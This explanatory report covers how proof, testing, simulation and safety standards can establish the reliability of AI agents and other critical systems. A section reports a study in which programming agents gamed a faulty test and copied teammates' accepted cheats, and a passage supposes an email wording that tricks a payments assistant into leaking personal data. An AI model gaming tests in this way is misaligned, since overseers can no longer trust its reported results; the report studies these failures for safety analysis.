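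Results are less clear for problems that involve time and quantities, as most payment rules do. Rosa and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 passed the automatic checks on at least 93% of these problems but matched the reference answer on only 7% to 25%. The comparison rejects some correct translations that differ from the reference answer, so the true accuracy is somewhere between the two rates, but nobody has measured it.

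One of the automatic checks used a second language model, the critic, to compare the translation with the original description. The researchers inspected 24 outputs by hand, mostly to test the critic, and its verdict matched theirs on 13. Seven of the 24 translations were unfaithful, and the critic had accepted three of those. This version of the critic used GPT-4.1 mini, so stronger critics may do better.

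People's ordinary wording seems to be less of an obstacle than it was. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, used goals that video game testers had written informally, and all six models translated more than 92% of them correctly. The best reached 96%. That is good for a single goal, but an agent usually has many rules. If each of 20 rules has an independent 96% chance of a correct translation, the chance that all of them are correct is

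0.96²⁰ ≈ 44%.

These tests also have a reference answer, so the description already contains everything that matters. But a user may forget to mention duplicate invoices, and then even a faithful translation of the rule will be incomplete.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plan for applying proof to AI raises all of these difficulties at once. Dalrymple and colleagues, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), propose that developers of powerful AI systems should provide three things:

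- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to inspection by others, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The tank is a small example with all three: the rules for the level and the sensor, the formula □(level ≤ 3), and the model checker. The guarantee can also be a number, such as a proved upper limit on the probability of harm.

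Andrew Dickson objects that nobody can model the physical world well enough. His example is the rover *Perseverance*, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers had a formal guarantee that the landing software was free of certain kinds of internal faults, but no proof that the rover would land safely. A short circuit could still have ended the mission. He cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions.

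Safety is even harder to prove in biology. Some advocates want machines that make DNA to come with a proof that their products are harmless. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the person's whole body, starting from detailed measurements of it. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

One reply is that this objection applies to a much stronger claim than the proposals need. Advocates have also suggested narrower guarantees, such as a DNA machine that cannot make certain known pathogens, a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or a chip that works only in an approved location. For the DNA machine, the proof would be about software that compares a requested sequence with a list, which is quite feasible.

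The reply is right about what engineers could prove, but the narrower guarantee protects against less. A dangerous sequence missing from the list would pass, and the proof would still be correct.

Dickson also asks for more precision than a safety proof requires, since a coarse model is enough if it errs on the side of caution. For a tank or a valve, such a model is short and easy to defend. For an unfamiliar virus, the only model biologists could be sure of would assume it could do almost anything, so no new sequence would ever pass. A practical safety proof therefore depends on whether anyone can write a model that is cautious enough to trust and still permits useful work. The chances vary by use and generally look lowest in the cases that worry people most.

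Hatfield-Dodds (2024) makes a broader case in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs against general properties. He says he likes formal verification and wants it to be part of a mixed approach, but he thinks its advocates promise too much, for three reasons.

He first argues that proof tools can't come close to handling the numbers inside a language model, even a small one with a few billion of them. Treating those numbers as exact doesn't help, because computers round them, so the proof would be about a different program. Neither difficulty applies to proofs about the software around the model.

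Next, he argues that the world model only shifts the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. At that point, he would rather people asked directly what could go wrong and why. He is blunter than Dickson about the DNA proposal, estimating that it needs a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Writing down a world model at least lets critics see its assumptions, but he is right that the proof adds no evidence that those assumptions are true.

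Finally, he considers using AI only to write proved software, instead of building generally capable AI. He likes the idea of such software but doubts it would work as a substitute. Explicit programs will not match machine learning at what it does best, and anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. The growth of LLM agents since 2024 has borne out that last point.

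### What a proof costs

For a long time, the amount of work a proof took settled most of these arguments in practice. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel, the central program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart. The proof took roughly 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and the software in a typical agent is much larger.

HACL\* is a larger example of the effort a proof takes. Bhargavan says it has 245,000 lines of proved source, which generate 135,000 lines of lower-level code, and that researchers and doctoral students wrote it over many years. The work continues after the proof is finished, because a change to the code can invalidate the proof. Cryspen reruns its proofs for every proposed change and accepts the change only if they still succeed.

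AI agents have since greatly reduced the labour. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of its agents, working under one researcher, wrote the proof in 11 days, and Trail of Bits put its length at 13 million lines of Lean. In October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents completed it in 24 days and found errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments.

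Lean-zip shows that agents can do this for working software too. People and companies are also proving more of the code they already depend on. A June 2026 presentation from Lean (2026) describes two examples:

- SampCert generates the random noise that Amazon's cloud service adds to statistics so that they don't reveal facts about individuals. It has more than 12,000 lines of proof, and for one common type of noise it runs more than twice as fast as a well-known alternative.
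- SymCrypt is Microsoft's main encryption library, which the company is rewriting in the programming language Rust. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust into Lean, so the proofs concern the code that ordinary engineers wrote, with no special simplified version.

### Why cheap proof leaves the hardest part

If proofs become easy to produce, developers should use them first on connecting code. Most of the bugs in the distributed systems and the encryption libraries were in that code, and effort was the usual reason for leaving it unproved. Developers will also find it practical to test a specification by proving dozens of its consequences, and they will be able to replace some assumptions about the environment with theorems about other software.

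Stating what an agent should do is a different kind of work. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line: if *n* is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy

*a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ.

Mathematicians have agreed on this statement for centuries. A reader can check that the Lean version matches it and leave the other 13 million lines to the proof checker. File compression is nearly as convenient, because "give back the original file" is precise and everybody wants it.

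The payments assistant has one rule of this quality, the cap on daily transfers. The privacy rule is harder to specify. Before anyone can prove that the assistant obeys it, someone has to decide whether a plumber's mobile number on an invoice is personal data, and whether the user's accountant still belongs on the approved list after moving to another firm. Two sensible users might answer differently, and the same user might change their mind after seeing an example. An AI system can suggest answers and write them out in logic within seconds. If it also writes the proof, the specification is the part people most need to read, because nothing else will reveal that the system chose the wrong answer.

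## How much can testing and simulation establish?

Testing avoids part of this difficulty because nobody has to write the privacy rule in logic first. An engineer can run the payments assistant on a thousand realistic invoices and show the resulting emails to the user, who will usually recognise a bad one. But testing covers only the runs the engineer carried out. How well those runs support a statistical claim about future runs depends mainly on how rare failures have to be.

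### The rule of three

Suppose an agent breaks a rule with the same probability *p* on every run, and no run affects any other. The chance that *n* runs in a row are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a long clean record would be a remarkable coincidence. By convention, statisticians look for the largest *p* that still gives such a record a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

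For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* independent runs without a failure. If the true rate were any higher, *n* runs would all succeed less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, since that probability also depends on what the engineer had reason to believe before testing.

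Aircraft engineers often aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three (*n* ≈ 3/*p*), demonstrating this through testing would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or some 342,000 years with a single copy of the system.

The target for an LLM agent is usually less strict. Showing that the payments assistant breaks its privacy rule in fewer than one run in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, which is practical. But a company running the assistant a million times a day could still have 100 violations a day. Lowering that bound to one a day would take 3 million clean runs.

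A single violation in 30,000 runs raises the upper bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or one in 6,300. The engineer would need about 47,000 runs in total, with no second violation, to bring the bound back to one in 10,000. Fixing the fault does not justify ignoring the bad run, because the clean runs tested the agent as it was before the fix.

### A billion hours

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone cannot show very high reliability. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA's Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, the first failure would come after more than a million years with one copy running, or after 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli then examine three ways to shorten the testing time.

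One approach is to extrapolate from past improvement. A program fails less often as programmers remove its bugs, and a reliability growth model fits a curve to this trend. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first bug had been removed and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the same curve continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and they would have to run the program for about 340,000 years to find the 23rd alone.

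Another way to shorten the wait is to test faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can try ten a second, the wait falls to 16 months. A flight control computer already receives about ten inputs a second, so testing at that speed saves no time.

The last approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion executions. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Testing also cannot show that a particular set of versions is free of this problem, because versions that fail together once in 10 million hours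 would probably run for a century without doing so.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees *t*₀ hours without a failure should expect another *t* hours without one with probability

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is one half, and the chance of another million is about one in a thousand. An observer can be more confident only with good reasons from elsewhere, such as the developers' record, and even a perfect record adds limited assurance. If a development method has succeeded on all of *n* earlier systems, the same kind of reasoning gives a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that it will succeed on the next, which is only 92% after ten successes.

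They also found that debugging brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In a military command system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

The argument also limits what advocates of proof can claim. Butler and Finelli point out that no experiment could determine whether proof or voting produces more reliable software at these levels, because the comparison would need the same impossible tests. People have to choose between them by reasoning about how each method works. Such reasoning has a mixed record, and Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses that find an accident improbable enough to permit operation often turn out to be wrong.

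### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best case for testing, since the failures are easy to count and a large fleet can cover great distances. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how many miles would be enough. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries for every 100 million miles driven. For deaths, the rule of three gives

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

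A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles, and the result would count only if nobody died. Answering more useful questions would take much longer.

| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cars' rate is no higher than the human rate, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
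| The cars' rate to within 20%, if it is close to the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The cars' rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The last row allows a 20% chance of missing the improvement. The hundred cars would need to drive for about 500 years to show the improvement in deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test-driving alone.

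By June 2026 the driverless taxi company Waymo had covered 271.3 million miles in five American cities without a human driver. It reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is about three crashes instead of 58. The 95% upper confidence bound on Waymo's crash rate is roughly 0.03 per million miles, far below the human rate of 0.21, so chance cannot explain the difference.

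Waymo's mileage is close to 275 million, but the company does not publish deaths as a separate category and says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. The two figures also cover different driving, since the national death rate includes every kind of road, while Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and its cities get little snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars keep to urban roads that have been mapped in advance.

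Waymo also gathered most of this evidence after release, while running its taxi service. It pools miles from many versions of the software because smaller groups of miles would give weaker statistics. The company therefore uses other methods to decide whether each new version is safe enough to release. That policy is reasonable, but it means that the most impressive road record in the industry is only indirect evidence about the newest version.

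### How LLM agents break the assumptions

The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the failure rate stays the same. All three assumptions are doubtful for an LLM agent.

Test runs are often not fully independent. Suppose an engineer gets 30,000 clean runs by writing 300 scenarios and repeating each one 100 times. If the assistant behaves almost identically each time it repeats a scenario, the engineer has effectively made only 300 observations. The upper bound on the failure rate is then one in 100 instead of one in 10,000.

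Small differences between a test and real use can also affect results greatly. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 656 cases in areas such as customer refunds and healthcare administration. When Claude Opus 5 only had to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead, it was right 97.7% of the time. When it had to investigate and act for itself, it succeeded in 60% to 66% of cases, depending on the kind of task. On tasks that required a single action, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded 61.1% of the time with one program connecting it to its tools and 49.6% with another. A score therefore applies to a particular combination of model, software and type of task, and a buyer who changes any of them needs a new test. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

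Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do, so failure-free hours from before an update count only if there is good reason to trust the change. Retraining a language model can alter its behaviour on any input, which makes that trust hard to justify. Repeating 30,000 automated runs after each update is practical, but repeating 3 million with people checking the emails may not be.

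Attackers create a different problem because they choose their inputs, while a failure rate is an average over the inputs an agent normally receives. Suppose one possible email in 100 million contains wording that makes the payments assistant send out its user's personal data. A test of 3 million ordinary emails would probably miss it, and the risk in ordinary use would be tiny. But someone who discovers the wording can send it to every user that same day. More random testing does little to limit this risk.

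### Agents that copy one another

Testing agents one at a time can also poorly predict what they will do together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade code aimed at particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

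Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. A program labelled the code "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

At a rate of 7%, about one agent in a team of 16 would cheat if each acted independently. If that agent's cheating is recorded as accepted and 94% of the others follow, about 15 will cheat. The agents' errors are not independent, much as the voting programs' errors were not, but these agents can also read each other's mistakes.

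Rejecting the cheats helped less than one might expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours, with nothing labelled. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents worked well before the system had accepted a cheat, but much less well afterwards.

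One sentence in the instructions greatly increased cheating, even without an example to copy. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated. An engineer could easily omit such a sentence from a test, or add it to the finished product, without thinking it important.

Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, but the other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. This ranking may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted. The 94% figure therefore doesn't predict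 how a team of payments assistants would behave, but it is a good reason to test the agents together, with each able to see what the others have done and whether the system accepted it.

### What testing does better than proof

Despite these limits, testing can find problems that a proof would never reveal, because it uses the real system. The proof about the tank assumed a one-step sensor lag. Running the actual pump for an afternoon would show whether the lag was one step or two.

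Real operation also turns up faults that nobody thought to include in a model. In May 2025, the front left wheel came off a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, and the passenger suffered a minor injury. Understanding AI, a newsletter, judged this to be the clearest case of Waymo being at fault among 45 serious crashes. The driving software played no part in the failure, so a proof about the car's decisions would have remained valid without preventing the crash.

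Tests can also expose a wrong specification. The assistant that sends one confirmation after ten payments satisfies its formula, but during a trial month nine suppliers would complain. Similarly, the agents that reported Vaid's faulty tests ran correct code and noticed that the expected answer was wrong. A proof tool given that answer as its specification would have rejected the correct code and accepted code that cheated to match it. Tests have this advantage only when someone compares the results with what they actually want, because an automatic test that checks for the wrong answer repeats the mistake every time it runs.

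### Simulation and the search for failures

Simulated trials are cheaper than real ones, and their failures hurt no one. A million simulated copies of a system, each running at normal speed, could complete 3 billion hours in about four months. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which revisits their earlier argument, Littlewood and Strigini accept that faster computers have made very long tests feasible. They also reject the common reading that their original paper set one numerical limit for all software, since a small shutdown program allows much better evidence than an air traffic control network. But as the number of trials grows, other doubts matter more, such as whether the simulator behaves like the real world and whether the test correctly separates passes from failures.

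Deciding whether a test has been passed is harder for agents because an agent can get the right result without doing the necessary checks. Lin and colleagues describe an agent that has to refund a duplicate charge. It might refund the right charge, for the right amount, without checking that the charge was a duplicate. A test that checks only the final balance will pass this agent, which may later refund a legitimate charge. Their test examines the whole trace and passes the agent only if it found the necessary evidence before acting.

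A simulator can also produce rare conditions on demand. Suppose the tank can spill only when its sensor sticks, and maintenance records show that this happens in one run in 10,000. Showing by ordinary trials that fewer than one run in a million ends in a spill would take 3 million clean runs. But an engineer can make the simulated sensor stick every time. After 300 clean runs of this kind, the rule of three limits the chance of a spill with a stuck sensor to 1%, and the overall chance is at most

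1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

This takes a ten-thousandth of the work, but it adds the assumptions that the maintenance records are right about how often the sensor sticks and that nothing else can cause a spill. If a blocked drain can also cause one, the 300 runs provide no information about spills caused that way.

*Complete Agent-driven Model-based Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021) proposes this approach for a driverless freight train. Testers would interfere with the position sensor to produce wrong or uncertain readings as often as they needed. Most tests would run on cloud computers, and a coordinating program would direct them towards situations that earlier tests had not covered. Some would use the real train to check that the software works with its hardware.

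For small parts of the train's software, they go further and choose tests that are certain to reveal any fault of a given kind. When there is an obstacle, one module brakes the train if it is moving and keeps it still if it is stationary. Three short tests are enough to show that the code matches its model if the code treats all positive speeds alike and has no hidden extra states. Engineers have to confirm both conditions by examining the code. There is no comparable way to sort a neural network's inputs into a few groups whose members the network is sure to treat alike.

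Waymo's cars have still driven too few miles to establish their rate of fatal crashes, so the company has used simulation to study them. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about how the software handles the kinds of crashes people already have, but it can't cover crashes that only a driverless car would cause, because the records contained none.

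Deliberate search is usually the quickest way to find failures. Testers try the inputs they think are most likely to cause failures, or have a program search for them, as in the fuzzing of lean-zip. The results do not give a failure rate, however. If 105 million clean runs had been independent samples of ordinary use, the rule of three would give an upper bound of one failure in 35 million. But the fuzzer chose inputs to break the program, so the true rate in ordinary use could be much lower, and an attacker who found an input the fuzzer missed could still make the program fail every time. Littlewood and Strigini regard stress testing as a way to find bugs, but a poor way to measure reliability.

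## How does the risk of harm change the method required?

An agent that misfiles one photograph in 10,000 is a good product. An agent that opens the wrong valve at a chemical plant one time in 10,000 could kill someone. Engineers therefore grade the risk before they decide how much evidence to ask for. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, gives the usual starting point:

risk = frequency × consequence.

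One event can have several consequences. If a washing machine's door opens while the drum is turning, the result may be a wet floor or a crushed finger, and engineers consider both. They then compare the risk with what the company or the authorities will accept.

Reversibility usually counts as part of severity. ISO 13849, a standard for machinery, divides injuries into slight ones, which normally heal, and serious ones, which normally don't. Its other factors are how often people come near the danger and whether they could avoid it.

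Whether an agent's mistakes can be reversed also determines which checks are useful. An accountant who reviews the payments assistant's work every Friday can often recover a duplicate payment. The same review would be too late to stop an email from revealing personal data.

### Safety integrity levels

The best-known grades come from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety systems that depend on electronics and software. Engineers assign a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4 to each safety function, which is a single protective task such as closing a tank's inlet when the tank gets too full.

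Suppose a tank would overflow once a year without its automatic shut-off, and the owner accepts one spill in 200 years. The shut-off may fail at most once in 200 emergencies, a probability of 0.005, which is in the range for SIL 2. If the tank holds acid and stands beside a river, the owner might accept only one spill in 5,000 years. The limit then falls to 0.0002, which is in the range for SIL 3, although the shut-off does the same job.

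| SIL | Chance of failure per emergency (functions needed less than once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (functions needed more often, or constantly) | Formal methods in specification, and formal proof in verification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | No recommendation |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Recommended |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | Recommended |
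| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | Highly recommended |

Testing can support much stronger safety claims for functions that a plant rarely needs than for those in constant use. By the rule of three, about 30,000 trials without a failure would support a claim of SIL 4 for the shut-off, and a good simulator could run that many. For a function in constant use, SIL 4 would take 300 million hours without a failure. With one copy running, that is about 34,000 years, and even SIL 1 would take 34 years.

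Lundteigen reports that some industries exclude SIL 4 because they think it is unrealistic to build and operate a function at that level. Railway signalling has many SIL 4 functions, partly because few other systems could reduce the risk.

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to one function, so it need not cover the whole plant. An LLM agent could plan production while a simple, separate shut-off meets the SIL, as long as engineers can show that the agent cannot disable the shut-off.

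### What "highly recommended" means

Experts disagree about where the strongest recommendation begins. Ladkin (2018), in *IEC Technical Specification on Formal Methods*, wrote that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 "highly recommends" formal methods at SIL 3 and SIL 4. Sources that go through the standard's tables put the line at SIL 4:

- Hennell, Woodcock and Woodward, in *The Safety Integrity Levels of IEC 61508 and a Revised Proposal*, reproduce the table for code verification from the 1998 edition. Formal proof is "recommended" at SIL 2 and 3 and "highly recommended" only at SIL 4.
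- Escher Technologies' *Embedded Software Development and Verification to IEC 61508 with Formal Methods* gives the same levels for specification, design and proof in the 2010 edition. The company sells proof tools, so it had no reason to understate the requirement.
- CASS (2024), a scheme that publishes checklists for assessors, expects a formal method for the specification only at SIL 4. At SIL 3 it looks for a specification tool or a "semi-formal" method, which may be where the confusion comes from.

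Even at SIL 4, proof is not strictly compulsory. In *Safety-critical software in machinery applications* (2011), Malm, Vuori and colleagues explain that developers who omit a highly recommended method have to justify doing so. One possible reason the paper gives is that few, if any, proven tools existed at the time.

CASS also lets developers run fewer tests on a software module if they show that their proofs cover the same cases. They still have to test properties such as speed.

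Hennell and colleagues object to the whole arrangement. Each technique finds particular kinds of fault, and the standard adds techniques as the SIL rises, but it gives no reason why the extra faults matter less at lower levels. They would have developers look for every kind of fault from SIL 2 upwards, using one complete set of techniques at SIL 2, two independent sets at SIL 3 and three at SIL 4. If each set left a 1% chance of failure, three would leave

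0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = one in a million.

This is a more logical way to grade effort, but multiplying the chances assumes that the sets miss faults independently, and the experiments with multiple versions of one program give reason to doubt that. The method's proponents also admit that the individual chances would be very hard to estimate.

In *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, Ladkin (2011) makes the more basic complaint that "use formal methods" is too vague to enforce. He imagines a company that gives the job to a summer intern, who uses a theorem prover to prove that the design meets the requirements. The company has used formal methods, but the intern may have misunderstood the requirements, or the product may follow a different design from the one she verified. Ladkin lists 26 tasks that formal methods could already do in industry, and suggests that assessors ask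 which ones the developer has completed.

He also points out that the standard mostly regulates how people develop software, and that nobody has reliably shown that following the process produces better software. A buyer can therefore learn from a high SIL how much care the developer should have taken, which is weaker evidence than a measured failure rate.

### What the 2024 specification adds

Part of Ladkin's proposal became IEC TS 61508-3-2, which the International Electrotechnical Commission published in August 2024 (IEC, 2024). Its main idea is the assurance point, which consists of two items and a provable property of the pair. For the tank, the items might be the source code and the written requirement for the shut-off, and the property would be that the code fulfils the requirement. Another assurance point could link the source code to the instructions the processor runs. An assessor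 can then see which links have a proof.

A developer who follows the specification must write the safety requirements unambiguously in a formal language. This matters because, according to *Proposal for Improving the Applicability of Formal Methods* (2015), most errors in critical systems arise in the requirements, which the 2010 edition doesn't require anyone to check for consistency or completeness.

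Under the IEC document, developers have to satisfy only the clauses that concern the stages where they use formal techniques. IEC also notes that some formal verification methods give a stated level of confidence below certainty, so formal verification does not always produce a proof.

A third edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication. Voting on the software part closed on 13 November 2026. According to IEC (2026), that part clarifies the requirements for formal methods and refers to the 2024 document. The general part, voted on under the same schedule, will mention artificial intelligence in its scope (IEC, 2026). However, its requirements for AI cover only hazard and risk analysis, and it refers readers to outside guidance for the rest. The new edition will therefore contain little about how to verify a neural network used in a safety function.

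### Aircraft and security products

Aircraft software follows a different standard, DO-178C, which assigns a level according to the worst effect a failure could have.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives the developer must meet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic, usually with many deaths | 71 |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 |
| C | Major, with much more work for the crew and possibly injuries | 62 |
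| D | Minor, with slightly more work for the crew | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

At level A, testers must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program closes a valve when the pressure is high and the pump is on, they need one pair of tests in which changing only the pressure changes the outcome, and another pair that does the same for the pump.

None of the levels requires proof. DO-333, a supplement from 2011, explains how developers may use formal methods in place of some reviews and tests. They have to justify every assumption and show that the method is sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. They also have to run some tests on the actual processor. Airbus had replaced unit tests with proofs for some of the A380's software before the supplement existed.

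The clearest requirement for proof comes from security. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, has seven assurance levels. At the highest, EAL7, developers must write formal descriptions of the product's security functions and its high-level design, and prove that the two correspond. The proof need not cover the code, and evaluators still test the product. Developers have to do this only if a customer or government requires EAL7, and very few products have reached that level.

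Regulators therefore mostly do not require proof for dangerous systems. Britain's Ministry of Defence came close in 1991, when it told suppliers of safety-critical software to use formal methods, but in 2004 it adopted a standard that sets goals and leaves the methods to the supplier. Today proof is compulsory for a few certificates, recommended for the most critical industrial software, and optional for aircraft. It appeals to many developers because it can replace some of the testing they would otherwise have to do.

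### Danger to life

Aviation's existing rules assume that people design the software and can trace each piece of code to a requirement. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, machine learning violates both assumptions.

The two bodies are writing a joint standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, to fill this gap. The 2025 draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Developers may use it only up to level C, so it offers no route to approval for machine learning whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. It would not cover typical LLM agents either, because developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.

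Publication of ED-324 has been delayed. In August 2025, the target was June 2026, and the committee was working through about 1,800 comments. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

Utah has taken a more permissive approach to a much smaller risk. On 5 October 2026, the state began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatment without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the system can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews the system's decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500. After that, a physician checks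 a weekly sample.

By the rule of three, if the physician finds no serious error in the first 100 cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3%. After 500 cases without one, it is about 0.6%. That rate may be tolerable for acne creams, since a patient can usually stop using a cream that irritates the skin, but it would be alarming for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose.

After the hundredth patient, the physician can no longer stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it. Much of the pilot's safety therefore comes from the short list of mild treatments, which limits the harm a bad prescription can do and requires no proof about the model.

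### Danger to the environment

Robots now inspect nuclear sites and offshore platforms, mainly to keep people away from radiation, heights and bad weather. *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* (Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues, 2021) explains that steering a robot remotely is safer than working on site, but the work often goes less well because the operator sees less and reacts later. Letting the robot make more decisions can recover some of that loss, but it also calls for stronger verification because nobody is there to take over when a decision is difficult.

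The verification method depends on how much the robot controls itself. For a robot that a person steers, engineers rely heavily on physical tests and on asking operators how well it works. For a drone that flies itself to a chosen part of an oil platform, they add simulation and mathematical analysis of the flight controls. The drone also needs an onboard fallback in case the radio link fails, because Fisher and colleagues warn that it could otherwise become an "uncontrolled missile". If the robot makes all its own decisions, engineers can try to prove that those decisions stay within fixed limits.

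In their example of a fully autonomous robot, the robot is sorting barrels of nuclear waste when it sees liquid spreading towards it from one of them. The liquid may be water or a radioactive leak. The robot could analyse it, move away or call someone, but its sensors may not be good enough for it to tell which action is right. An engineer could prove that the robot always reports liquid it has detected and never drives through it. As with the tank's lagging sensor, that proof would not guarantee that the robot's beliefs about the liquid are correct.

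Nuclear regulators ask for a safety case specific to each system. In *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, 2026), authorities and technical organisations from nine countries agree that their common positions also apply to robots, autonomous systems and AI. The operator and the regulator must agree at the start of a project on what evidence will demonstrate safety. For programmable chips in safety systems, the checks must be sufficient to demonstrate safety, and examples include formal verification, simulation and black-box testing. The regulators also expect developers to avoid complexity that would make a credible demonstration of safety impossible.

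That last expectation is harder for a neural network to meet than a recommendation to use formal methods would be. A developer can comply only by choosing a design simple enough to check. The expectation matters most for systems that shut down or cool a reactor, which are the task force's main concern. A robot that only inspects barrels can usually work under looser rules, because a separate system prevents accidents.

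### Danger to money

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes. Its staff had installed new software on seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function that the new instructions accidentally switched on. That server made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

A proof about the new program would not have helped, because the server that caused the loss was running a different program. Knight needed an automatic limit on its total position. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could block orders.

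The market-access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, already required such controls. Before orders reach an exchange, brokers must check them and stop any that would exceed a set amount of credit or capital, or that appear to be mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the rule. The rule does not require proof that the trading program or the checks work correctly, although engineers can fairly easily prove properties such as a limit on a running total.

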